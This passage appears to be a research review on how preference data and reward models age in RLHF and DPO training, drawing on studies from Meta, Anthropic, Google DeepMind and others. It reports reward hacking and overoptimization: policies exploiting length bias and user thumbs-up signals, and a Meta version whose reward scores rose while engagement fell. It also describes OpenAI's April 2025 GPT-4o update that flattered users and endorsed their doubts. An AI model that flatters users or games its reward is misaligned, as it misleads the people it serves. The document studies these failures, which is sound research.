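Random guessing would score 50%. On batches that came after their training data, the reward models mostly scored between 55% and 60% on static chat and between 50% and 55% on interactive chat. The September model was therefore barely better than chance at predicting which reply an annotator would choose in interactive chat a month later. On its own batch, the December model scored 74.2% on static chat and 66.9% on interactive chat.

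The test pairs change across each row, so a reward model can look out of date when the next batch is merely harder. Comparing scores within a column avoids this problem because only the reward model changes. In the last column for static chat, the November model scores 61.9% and the December model 74.2%. The December model did as well on the December batch as on the September batch, so the December batch can't have been too difficult or too noisy to predict.

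A shortage of data doesn't explain the low scores either. The October model trained on all the data the September model had, plus another batch, yet the two did equally well on the November static pairs.

On older batches, accuracy held steady or rose slightly as Meta added data. Accuracy on September's pairs rose from 72.5% to 74.2% in static chat and from 60.8% to 64.4% in interactive chat, though it fell by about a point on October's interactive pairs. So one reward model could fit the old and new choices together, which would have been difficult if annotators had reversed their preferences. Nie and colleagues credit the stable guidelines they gave annotators. Because every reward model trained on all the earlier batches, the results don't show whether the old comparisons helped with the new ones.

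Nie and colleagues also report accuracy on all the data pooled, which rose from 65.2% to 74.6% for static chat. This rise is weak evidence about how preference data ages, because each later reward model had trained on more of the pool.

### How much of the gap is aging?

Adding a batch's labels to the training data raised accuracy on that batch by 12 to 17 points over the previous reward model. The age of the older labels probably doesn't explain most of this gap, because the effect of aging should grow with time and the gap mostly didn't. The September model's accuracy fell about 15 points in the first 25 days, then showed no further net drop over the next 72. It scored 57.2% on the October static pairs, 55.8% on November's and 57.5% on December's.

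Perhaps accuracy fell immediately to a minimum set by a few general preferences that every batch shares. The one sign of gradual aging is that the November model beat the September model by 4.4 points on the December static pairs, but the October model did slightly worse than the September one. Nie and colleagues don't say how many pairs each test had. With 1,000 pairs, a difference of two points between models could easily be chance.

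The gap is also surprisingly large. Le and colleagues found a loss of only about 12 points between Anthropic's chats and NVIDIA's data, which came from different companies about three years apart. Meta's batches came from one product, about a month apart, under guidelines that changed little. A month of changes in the chat model's writing seems unlikely to have lowered accuracy as much as all the differences between the two public datasets.

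One possible explanation is that the reward models had an advantage on their own batches. Nie and colleagues don't say, when presenting these results, whether they held the test pairs out of training. If they didn't, part of the 12 to 17 points comes from memorization. The reward models can't have memorized much, because they still got about a third of the interactive pairs wrong. But even held-out pairs can resemble the training pairs in ways that future data won't. Both sets may come from the same annotators and characters, and in interactive chat possibly from the same conversation. A reward model could learn that a certain annotator likes jokes, or that replies from one rewriting prompt usually win, and neither pattern would help much the following month.

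Another experiment in the same paper points in this direction. Three annotators judged each of a set of pairs from user traffic, and the team split the data before training. Fresh labels then made much less difference:

| Test labels | Before training on this data | After training on one random label per pair |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator's choice, picked at random | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| Pairs on which all three annotators agreed | 66.8% | 71.0% |

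The model scored well above chance before this training, so it was probably an existing reward model. If so, new labels from the same source raised its accuracy by one to four points. The experiment may have used far fewer labels than a full batch, which would also make the gain smaller. The results show that noisy test labels can hide an improvement. Noise matters less in training, where single labels worked as well as unanimous ones.

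Meta's annotation work also changed during the project. The team revised its questions as it found new failures and as it added features such as image generation. It also changed the guidelines and the mix of data after one version used too many emojis. Any of these changes could make a new batch of labels harder for an old reward model to predict, even if the replies had stayed the same.

In a long chat, changes in responses are also hard to separate from changes in prompts. The prompt includes everything the chat model has already said, so a new model changes the prompts too. Earlier turns can strongly influence later replies. When Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model during training, the policy still went from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply in 120 steps, apparently by copying the style of earlier turns.

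### Experiments that change one thing at a time

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) used translation to test the effects of changing prompts and responses separately. The study machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both in OpenAI's English summary comparisons into French, Spanish and German, and kept the original human choices. A small public reward model picked the preferred summary in 72.3% of the English pairs. Its accuracy fell to 70.3% when only the posts were translated, 65.7% when only the summaries were, and 64.4% when both were.

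Accuracy therefore fell more than three times as much when the responses changed as when the prompts changed. The reward model also became overconfident when the summaries changed, so its scores were a poor indicator of the drop in accuracy. However, translation is an odd substitute for a newer chat model. Clumsy translation may also have removed the difference that made a labeller prefer one summary, in which case the old label no longer fitted the new pair.

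*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model Induced by Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) comes closer to the developer's problem. To change the prompts, the study trained on Reddit summaries and tested on news summaries that the same people had labelled. To change the responses, it kept the prompts of UltraFeedback, a public preference set, and had versions of Llama 3 write new answers, which GPT-4 labelled using the original set's procedure. Under both changes, the scores implied by a DPO-trained policy predicted preferences less well than a separate reward model did. Because GPT-4 labelled the new responses, that test can't show how human labels would have held up.

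In *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, Kutalev and Markoff (2024) of SaluteDevices, a company in Moscow, trained a reward model on responses from GPT-4, Llama, Mistral and other models, then tested it on pairs of responses from their own chat model. It agreed with human assessors only 56% of the time, about the same accuracy as Meta's reward models had on later static batches. The training and test responses were not written far apart in time, so the accuracy was probably low in large part because different models wrote them, though prompts and labelling may also have differed.

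Kutalev and Markoff also found out what the reward model had learned. They trained another one on data in which the longer response won exactly as often as the shorter one, and split the test pairs by which response people preferred:

| Task | Test pairs | Accuracy when the longer response was better | Accuracy when the shorter response was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | From the preference dataset | 78.1% | 59.4% |
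| Summarization | Written by their own model | 71.7% | 33.7% |
| Translation | From the preference dataset | 90.0% | 78.1% |
| Translation | Written by their own model | 72.2% | 36.5% |

The reward model could recognize a good short translation among familiar responses, but on responses from the researchers' own model it usually chose the longer one, whether or not people agreed. Its preference for length transferred to these responses, while the rest of what it had learned about quality largely did not. An average over all the pairs would hide this, because the errors on pairs where people preferred the shorter response are partly offset by the successes on pairs where they preferred the longer one.

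These studies make it plausible that a change in responses can lower a reward model's accuracy to near chance, but they don't show how much of Meta's gap came from that change. Meta could test this by having the December chat model answer the September prompts, then giving the new pairs to the same annotators with the September instructions. If the September reward model still scored about 57%, the change in responses would explain the gap. If it scored near 70%, the cause would be the prompts, the annotators or the way Meta ran the test.

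Accuracy on stored pairs is only a rough guide to how well a reward model will train a policy. In Meta's one direct test of the outcome, Nie and colleagues trained the same checkpoint on two sets of prompts, one from conversations with the latest model and one from conversations with earlier versions, and released both resulting models to randomly chosen users. The recent prompts raised one of Meta's measures of engagement by 10.6% and the other by 1.6%. This is good evidence that old conversations make worse training material, but it concerns the age of prompts, not of human labels.

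### Fresh labels that reward the wrong thing

Meta measures engagement by breadth, the average share of days on which a person uses the characters, and depth, the amount of use among people who use them. Seven of the eight versions released after launch improved on their predecessors in week-long tests. The annotators comparing replies also chose the more engaging one, whereas Llama 2 annotators had judged whether an answer was helpful or safe. If a reward model trained on those older labels failed on the new ones, it might be because Meta now wanted something different. The older labels might still be the better guide to honest or useful answers.

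Up-to-date labels didn't prevent overoptimization, even for engagement. When Meta trained its twelfth version, the reward model scored the new replies higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time on user traffic, compared with win rates of 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal traffic the win rate was only 43.7%. People who used this version spent less time with it, and engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning, a limit based largely on this one failure.

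The fastest labels come from users, who give a thumbs-up or keep talking. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict these reactions and found them too easy to exploit. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often gave one to the concrete answer that followed, so the reward favoured long answers over useful questions. Many reactions came at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common. Meta used these signals only to help select training examples, not as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

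OpenAI had already had problems with feedback of this kind. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings were recent and came from real users, so outdated responses were not the obvious problem. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

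Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a flattering answer one point below an honest one, while user ratings score it two points above. With a 20% weight on the ratings, the honest answer scores 0.4 points higher overall. At 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, even though the main signal is unchanged and still correctly scores the honest answer higher.

OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company trusted the test results and released the update. It began to withdraw it on 28 April. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, quotes its first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A week-long test of engagement, like the ones Meta uses, could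 miss the same fault.

OpenAI presents its account as an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past chats. OpenAI doesn't say what went into the main reward signal, so outsiders can't tell whether older human comparisons had helped limit the flattery.

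## Training directly on stored pairs: who wrote the responses and who labelled them

In Meta's tests, a reward model trained on old comparisons was less accurate on later responses. DPO doesn't score the responses that the policy goes on to write, so a developer who has only old pairs depends on people's choices between old responses also teaching the policy how to write new ones.

Since 2024, several groups have tested how well training directly on stored pairs works, mostly by comparing pairs that other models wrote with pairs that the policy wrote. Their results disagree, in large part because they started from different models and tested different tasks.

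### What the DPO loss leaves undecided

The DPO loss depends on a single quantity for each pair, the margin

$$m = \log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y^{-}\mid x)},$$

which measures how far training has raised the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, and each training step moves the policy's parameters in the direction

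$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y^{+}\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y^{-}\mid x)\big].$$

The formula includes only the chosen and rejected responses, and its bracketed term pushes the probability of the chosen one up and the rejected one down. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ shrinks as the policy learns the pair. With $\beta = 0.1$, it falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.05 when the margin $m$ reaches 30 nats.

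Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and the starting policy writes A and B equally often. All the stored pairs compare A with B, and A wins four times out of five. With $\beta = 1$, the loss is lowest when the policy makes A four times as likely as B. A policy that writes A 80% of the time, B 20% and C never meets this condition, but so does a policy that writes A 8% of the time, B 2% and C 90%. Both have the same loss, even if C is gibberish.

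In a real model, all responses share the same parameters, so what happens to C depends on what it has in common with A and B. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three responses that a model describes by two features. The first has only one feature, the third has only the other, and the second has half of each. We can think of them as a curt answer, a medium one and a long one, and assume that the starting policy writes each a third of the time.

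If people prefer the medium answer to the curt one, the policy shifts weight from the first feature to the second. A large enough shift leaves the curt answer at 9%, the medium one at 24% and the long one at 67%. The medium answer has become less likely even though people chose it, and the long answer's share has doubled even though nobody labelled it. The developer wants this result if long answers are best. If the extra length is padding, DPO has made the same error that reward models make when they extrapolate, and there is no score that might reveal it.

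### How much coverage each method needs

Song and colleagues turn the problem into two conditions. They assume that the starting policy wrote the labelled responses, and they look at how much more likely another policy might make any of them. Global coverage requires a single limit that holds for every policy, prompt and response:

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}} \quad\text{for all } \pi,\ x,\ y.$$

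Local coverage requires a limit only for policies near the start:

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\varepsilon} \quad\text{whenever } \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}) \le \varepsilon.$$

Global coverage requires the source of the labelled data to have a reasonable chance of producing any response a policy could give. Local coverage requires this only for responses that a nearby policy would give.

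The paper proves that DPO needs global coverage, while local coverage is enough for RLHF. DPO falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\delta}$, and RLHF by at most a constant times $C_{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the average squared error of the learned rewards on responses like the labelled ones. The RLHF bound is never larger than the DPO bound and can be far smaller.

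RLHF needs less because it samples from the current policy and applies the KL penalty to those samples. If the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, the trained policy's KL divergence from its starting point is at most $2R'/\beta$ nats, which is 20 nats for $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. DPO is derived from an objective with the same penalty, but DPO training applies it only to the stored responses.

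The counterexample in the paper again has three responses, and the starting policy generates only the first two. Song and colleagues generously assume that DPO learns the rewards of those two almost perfectly. If each learned reward is 0.01 too low and $\beta = 0.1$, the trained policy gives each of the two responses $e^{-0.1}$, or 90.5%, of its ideal probability. The remaining 9.5% of the probability must go to the third response. Because the starting policy never generates that response, the KL divergence is infinite, and the trained policy's overall score, reward minus the KL penalty, is minus infinity.

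This worst-case result proves that a terrible policy can fit the data almost perfectly, not that training will find one. Real language models also give every response some tiny probability, so the divergence would be huge instead of infinite. But $C_{\text{glo}}$ can still be too large to guarantee anything. If the starting policy gives each token of a fifty-token response a probability of one in a thousand, the whole response has a probability of $10^{-150}$, and $C_{\text{glo}}$ must be at least $10^{150}$.

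RLHF's guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. A policy whose KL divergence from its starting point is at most 20 nats could still give, a tenth of the time, a response that was $e^{200}$ times less likely before training. RLHF would also fail on the same counterexample if the reward model could give the third response an unlimited score, but developers usually prevent this by clipping or normalizing scores.

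The proof also assumes that the starting policy wrote the labelled responses. In retained preference data, an earlier model wrote them, so RLHF probably loses part of the advantage shown in the proof.

Song and colleagues also tried a cheap repair called HyPO. It trains on the stored pairs with the ordinary DPO loss, and adds a KL penalty on responses that the policy has just written. Nobody labels those responses. The team tested it on OpenAI's summarization comparisons with two sizes of Pythia, and GPT-4 judged the results:

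| Policy | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 45 nats |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27 nats |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69 nats |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49 nats |

Full RLHF still had a higher win rate in the earlier results that the paper cites. But some of the damage from training on stored pairs seems to come from drift, which a developer can limit without collecting new labels.

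### The same labels, used offline and online

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how much better online training does than offline training, then looked for the cause. They used four public sets of preference data: OpenAI's summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness chats, Anthropic's harmlessness chats, and votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two models. For each set, they trained a preference model with 11 billion parameters on the human labels. They used this "gold model" to relabel the stored pairs and later to judge the finished policies.

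Offline policies, with 770 million parameters, trained on the relabelled pairs. Online policies of the same size trained on pairs of their own responses, labelled by a smaller preference model. That model had trained on the same relabelled pairs, so the online policies got fresh responses but no new information about the gold model's preferences. Both kinds of policy used IPO, a method similar to DPO that pushes the margin towards a fixed target.

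Online training won under these conditions, though that wasn't an obvious outcome. At a given KL divergence, the online policies generally beat a fixed reference policy more often than the offline policies did, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The gap was widest for summaries and helpfulness. The offline policies had an advantage in tuning, since the team tried many settings for them and only one for the online policies.

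Tang and colleagues tested five explanations for the gap. The most natural is coverage, because an online policy sees a wider range of responses as it changes. The team saved every pair from an online run, about 4,000 batches of 32, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. Although the new policy saw the same pairs and labels, overall it did little better than with the original stored pairs. Chatbot Arena was probably an exception, since the new policy came close to the online result there. When the team kept the pairs in their original order, the offline run repeated the online one. Only heavy shuffling made the results worse, so a policy seems to learn most from pairs that resemble what it is currently writing.

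The stored responses might also just have been poor. To check, the team had the finished online policies write both responses in each pair and the gold model choose between them. These responses were much better than the originals, but a policy trained on them offline improved only slightly on its starting point.

Offline policies were worse than separate preference models at telling good responses from bad, but this didn't explain why they wrote worse responses. Used as classifiers, they picked the gold model's choice in at most about 70% of the stored pairs, while the preference models reached 70% to 90% on their training data. Offline policies that classified better didn't write better, and the online policies wrote the best responses despite doing slightly worse than chance at classifying the stored pairs. Offline training also made the winning responses in the stored pairs less likely,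 as in the example of the curt and medium answers.

The team then replaced IPO with a loss that trains the model only to imitate the winner of each pair. Online training still did better, except on Chatbot Arena, where offline training did as well or slightly better. But with this loss, training on the shuffled online pairs worked about as well as online training, so coverage explains much more of the gap than it did with IPO.

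Larger policies, with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap but did not close it. On two of the three tasks tested, they came much closer to online results when trained on the shuffled online pairs. The gap narrowed more slowly when they were trained on the original stored pairs.

Including responses from the starting policy was the only change to the stored data that helped consistently. Pairing responses from the starting policy with responses from a partly trained one worked better than pairing responses from a partly trained policy with responses from a fully trained one, even though both kinds of pairs contained a clear contrast.

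The shuffled pairs covered everything the online policy wrote, but not everything the offline policy might write once it began to drift in its own direction, so these findings don't necessarily contradict the proof about coverage. No finite set of pairs has the coverage the proof requires, and Tang and colleagues suspect that this is why the theory fails in practice.

The experiment's setup also favoured stored data. Before preference training, the team fine-tuned every policy on both responses from all the stored pairs, so the policies started out writing responses much like the stored ones. The gap could well be wider for a later model that starts out writing very differently from its old pairs.

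### When fresh responses matter most

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) asked when a policy gains from training on its own latest responses. They built tasks in which a simple rule about length decides which response is better, so they could measure a policy's true quality exactly. A reward model learned the rule from stored pairs, then scored the policy's new responses.

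| What the rule favours | Stored responses | Effect of fresher responses |
|---|---|---|
| The shortest response | Similar to the starting policy's | Faster learning and shorter responses |
| The shortest response | 95% cut short, 5% from the starting policy | Faster learning, with a larger advantage |
| A response of average length | Similar to the starting policy's | Hardly any |

Fresh responses helped when the labels favoured something the starting policy rarely wrote. If the policy already wrote responses of about the right length, stale ones did almost as well. The same pattern appeared in a toy problem where the researchers supplied the true reward, so errors in a reward model can't be the whole explanation. The pattern also held for a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions, with labels from a gold reward model.

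The responses in these tests became stale within moments. The policy generated either 64 responses at a time and updated once, or up to 256 and updated four times, so the oldest responses were only three updates behind the policy. Even that lag slowed learning when the target was far away. This result can't safely be extrapolated to data that is several model generations old, but it suggests that distance matters more than time.

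Tajwar and colleagues also had the policy write several responses, ranked them with the reward model and applied the DPO loss to the resulting pairs. On the two tasks that favour short responses, this method learned faster and ended with better results than DPO on stored pairs. On the average-length task, the two methods performed similarly. A judge trained on human votes can replace the reward model in this method, as a later section describes.

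DPO made chosen responses less likely with the small Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, but with Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback it made them more likely and rejected responses less likely. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model and to sharper contrasts in the data, since UltraFeedback often pairs a strong model's response with a weaker model's. Old pairs with a clear difference in quality may therefore be safer to train on than pairs of similar quality.

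### Pairs from other models can still help

In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) kept the DPO loss fixed and changed only the source of the responses. They started from two 8-billion-parameter models, one of them Llama 3.1 Instruct. The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback, where a pool of models answered each of 60,000 prompts. For the on-policy pairs, each starting model answered the same prompts. They used a public reward model from the Skywork series in place of human judgment.

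On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, the better source depended on the task. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 and adjust for answer length:

| Task | Win rate with on-policy pairs, minus win rate with off-policy pairs |
|---|---|
| Coding | +7.02 points |
| Mathematics | +5.72 points |
| Creative writing | −2.85 points |
| Personal recommendations | −3.29 points |

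Li and Khashabi explain that mathematics and code have right answers, while people can like many different stories. The split is plausible but needs a larger test, because AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, so each category is small and differences of three points could easily be noise.

Their result for mixtures is stronger. Across all of AlpacaEval, on-policy and off-policy pairs did about equally well, and half of each did better than either, with the same total number of pairs:

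| Starting model | Pairs drawn from | Before training | Off-policy only | On-policy only | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | UltraFeedback | 24.4% | 27.9% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | HelpSteer2 | 24.4% | 24.8% | 25.1% | 29.1% |
| Tulu 3 8B | UltraFeedback | 8.5% | 14.2% | 15.2% | 20.6% |
| Tulu 3 8B | HelpSteer2 | 8.5% | 14.7% | 15.3% | 21.1% |

Other models' responses added a kind of variety that the policy couldn't produce alone. When the team raised the randomness of the policy's own sampling, or asked it for different answers, both the answers and the trained model got worse. Keeping only the 40% of UltraFeedback pairs with the highest reward scores improved the mixture further.

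UltraFeedback's responses come from models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4, which was stronger than either model being trained. Retained preference data usually comes from a model's weaker predecessors, so a developer can't assume that results for off-policy data here also apply to old data. The mixtures show that responses from other models can be useful, but part of the benefit may come from including stronger models in the pool.

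Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that the starting model can reverse the answer. They trained several models for two rounds and used either UltraFeedback's responses or the model's own in each round. PairRM, a public model that compares two responses, labelled every pair, so the two sources differed in their writers but not in their labeller. The table gives gains on AlpacaEval in points, again adjusted for length:

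| Starting point | Gain from UltraFeedback responses | Gain from the model's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +3.14 | +9.45 |
| Llama-3, after a round on UltraFeedback | +0.10 | +12.84 |
| Zephyr-7B | +12.65 | +5.58 |
| Zephyr, after a round on UltraFeedback | +3.00 | +12.51 |
| Phi-2 | +0.16 | −1.60 |
| Phi-2, after a round on UltraFeedback | +0.47 | −1.05 |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from training on its own responses as from training on UltraFeedback's, while Zephyr gained only 0.4 times as much from its own. After one round on UltraFeedback, however, Zephyr gained four times as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback's. Zephyr reached a win rate of 33.3% with UltraFeedback in the first round and its own responses in the second, but only 19.2% with its own responses in both.

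Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already gone through preference training at Meta, while this version of Zephyr had only learned to imitate good answers. Sun and colleagues argue that a model first needs varied examples to learn what the labeller likes, and then gains more from high-quality responses close to its own. To test this, they trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. These responses added 5.4 points when used in the first round of training and 8.6 when used after a round on UltraFeedback.

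They also propose a quick test for choosing a source. The developer has the labelling model compare the policy's responses with the stored ones for the same prompts, and trains on whichever source wins more often. A score above 0.5 favours the policy's own responses. Llama-3 scored 0.62, Zephyr 0.40 and Phi-2 0.23, and in the first round of training each model gained more from the source the test favoured. The test failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses, when it scored 0.58 but still gained more from the stored UltraFeedback responses.

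If the rule holds more widely, stored pairs lose their value for training a policy directly once the policy usually writes better responses than those in the pairs. For a series of steadily improving models, that could happen within a generation or two. The pairs may still be useful for a first stage of training, before the model starts learning from its own output.

*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) provides the most recent evidence for training on a model's own responses, and extends it beyond English. EuroLLM, with 9 billion parameters, and a smaller model, aya, wrote 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts in each of seven languages. Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model trained only on English preferences, scored the responses. For each prompt, the team paired the highest-scoring response with one that scored about two standard deviations below the average, then trained on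 these pairs with DPO.

Using another model's responses reduced the benefit. When trained on its own responses, EuroLLM beat its original version on open-ended answers in all seven languages, with win rates between 54% and 58% according to one judging model. Gains on structured benchmarks were mostly about a point or less, so a poor choice of responses couldn't reduce them by much. Online training did no better than training on a single batch of responses from the starting model. That fits Google DeepMind's finding that stored pairs help most when they stay close to the starting policy.

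### A fixed labeller in almost every study

These six papers say a lot about who should write the responses. They say much less about who should judge them:

| Study | Who wrote the responses | Who labelled them |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | OpenAI's 2020 models and Reddit users; UltraFeedback's pool of models; the policy itself, for HyPO's penalty | People for the summaries; GPT-4 for UltraFeedback; nobody for the policy's own responses |
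| Tang and colleagues | The writers of four public sets; the policy at various stages of training | A gold model fitted to old human labels, or a smaller model fitted to the gold model's choices |
| Tajwar and colleagues | The starting policy; UltraFeedback's pool; the policy during training | A length rule or a gold reward model for stored pairs; a reward model fitted to stored pairs for new responses |
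| Li and Khashabi | The pools behind UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2; the starting policy | A fixed Skywork reward model |
| Sun and colleagues | UltraFeedback's pool; Llama-3; the policy before each round | PairRM, for every pair |
| Zhang and colleagues | The starting policy; another model | A fixed Skywork reward model |

The right-hand column contains no new human judgments of a new model's responses. Any human labels are the old ones, and in most rows a model has replaced or relabelled them. Models also judged the finished policies, except on benchmarks with known answers.

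Using the same labelling model throughout makes experiments easier to interpret, because a change in who wrote the responses can't be confused with a change in the labelling standard. It also limits which errors new responses can correct. Suppose the labelling model gives slightly higher scores to answers that open with a compliment. A policy that trains on its own responses will learn to write more compliments, and a new batch of responses scored by the same model will strengthen the habit. New human labels could reverse it, because people who have read many of these compliments might start marking them down.

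So when one of these studies finds that on-policy data works better, it has shown that a policy learns a fixed set of preferences more efficiently from its own responses. Anyone with old labels can therefore get part of the benefit of fresh data without new human labelling. Whether new human judgments would add much more is a separate question, and to answer it a team would have to pay for human labels on a new model's responses and compare them with a reward model's labels on the same pairs. Labelling in repeated rounds, which Google DeepMind tested in 2026, also raises the question of what to do with earlier comparisons once newer ones arrive.

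## Repeated rounds of labelling: whether to keep the old comparisons

A developer who pays for new comparisons after each round of training accumulates several batches, each comparing responses from a different model. The earlier batches cost nothing to reuse, but they cover models that are no longer in use. The next reward model can train on every batch, only the newest, or a sample from each. In 2022, Anthropic kept all its comparisons. Later experiments with simulated labellers mostly support that choice for reward models, as long as the developer keeps adding new comparisons.

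### Anthropic's weekly updates

Anthropic turned to repeated rounds because its reward models were least accurate when comparing the best responses. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained chat assistants with up to 52 billion parameters and checked the calibration of the reward models behind them. A reward model is calibrated if its predictions match how often people choose each response. For example, when a score gap implies a 73% preference, people should choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. Calibration was very good across all the stored helpfulness pairs, but accuracy dropped as the team limited the test to pairs in which both responses scored highly.

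The reward model is less accurate on high-scoring responses for several reasons. Good responses are harder to tell apart, their scores tend to be close together, and the data contained few excellent responses to learn from. Bai and colleagues thought this shortage was the main problem, and it is the one that a developer can fix by buying more labels. The lower accuracy matters because policy training raises scores, so the policy ends up writing the kind of response that the reward model judges least reliably.

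In one test, reward models trained only on responses from models badly misjudged unfamiliar writing. The test used two answers to a question about how American presidential elections work. One was an admission of not knowing. The other, written by Anthropic's researchers, was a fluent explanation of the electoral college with subtle errors. The reward models scored the fluent answer far higher.

As a remedy, the team trained the best policy it could, asked workers to compare its responses, added the new comparisons to all the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies on the combined data. It repeated this about once a week for five weeks. RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, so the team deployed several policies at once, taken from different rounds and stages of training.

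OpenAI tried repeated labelling with GPT-2 in 2019, before Anthropic used it. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, credits both Anthropic and OpenAI's 2020 summarization project with the method. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic added the explanation about high scores and a human test that compared equal amounts of old and new data.

The helpfulness comparisons came in three batches. The first held 44,000 comparisons of responses from the starting model. The second held 52,000 comparisons of responses that an early reward model had selected, usually as the best of 16 from the starting model. The third held 22,000 comparisons of responses from the weekly RLHF policies. A reward model trained on all three batches was less accurate on each later one, picking the preferred response in 74% of held-out pairs from the first, 70% from the second and 67% from the third.

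Workers clearly preferred policies trained with the third batch to policies trained without it. This alone proves little, because the newer policies had about 20% more data and better training settings. So the team trained two more policies with identical settings, one on the 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's responses and the other on the same number of comparisons, about 15,000 from each batch. Workers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, and extra data can't be the reason.

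This is good evidence from human judges against relying on old comparisons alone. It is less clear why the mixture did better. The pool of workers changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues expect that its quality improved. The conversations in the later batches also differed, because better models had written half of each one. And since a third of the mixture was old, the experiment can't show whether those comparisons helped, hurt or made no difference. Training a third policy on 44,000 newer comparisons would have answered that, and Anthropic had enough of them.

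Weekly updates didn't make the reward model reliable either. It predicted that workers would prefer the trained policies by a much wider margin than they did. Much of the error came from the prompts. In training, each policy wrote one reply to a stored conversation involving other models. In the human test, workers chatted with the new policies from the start, and the conversations went differently. New labels on a policy's responses don't fix this if the developer keeps training with old conversations.

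The harmlessness data had a separate problem. Bai and colleagues had 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, but collected none on the RLHF policies. Workers had tried to provoke the model and chosen the *more* harmful of its two replies, so the data contained many examples of what to avoid and few of a thoughtful answer to a bad request. Earlier in the project, policies trained on such data recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Collecting more comparisons under the same instructions would probably have done little to fix this, and they planned to ask workers for the best reply instead.

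### Keep, sample or discard

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested what to do with earlier batches. They used a gold reward model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues had, but ran four rounds of labelling instead of one. Each round went as follows:

1. The latest policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold reward model chooses the better response in each pair.
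3. The researchers combine the new comparisons with those from earlier rounds.
4. They train a new reward model on the combined set, always from the same initial checkpoint.
5. They optimize a policy against that reward model for 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. The reward models had 70 million parameters in most runs and 160 million in others, and the gold model had 7 billion. Everything interesting about the old comparisons happens in the third step, where Wolf and colleagues tried three rules:

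| Rule for earlier comparisons | Training set in round four | Share from the newest batch | Gold score in round four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 1,000 | 100% | Well above a single round |
| Sample equally from every round | 1,000 | 25% | Slightly above discarding |
| Keep them all | 4,000 | 25% | The highest, chiefly between 50 and 200 nats |

All three rules did far better than stopping after the first round. The first-round policy's gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point, while scores under all three rules stayed positive at large distances. Keeping every comparison was already the best rule in the second round. Most of the benefit of repeating the process came by the third round, and later gains were small.

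Some overoptimization remained under every rule. The average scores of the trained reward model and the gold model moved closer together with each round, but when Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distribution of scores, they found that the two models still diverged in every round once the policy had moved a long way. A few badly overrated responses can do a lot of harm in policy training without changing the average much.

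Keeping all the old comparisons makes training longer. If each of four rounds adds 1,000 comparisons, the reward models train on 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and then 4,000, or 10,000 in all, compared with 4,000 if the developer discards each old batch. For a developer who pays people to label, the extra training usually costs little compared with the labelling.

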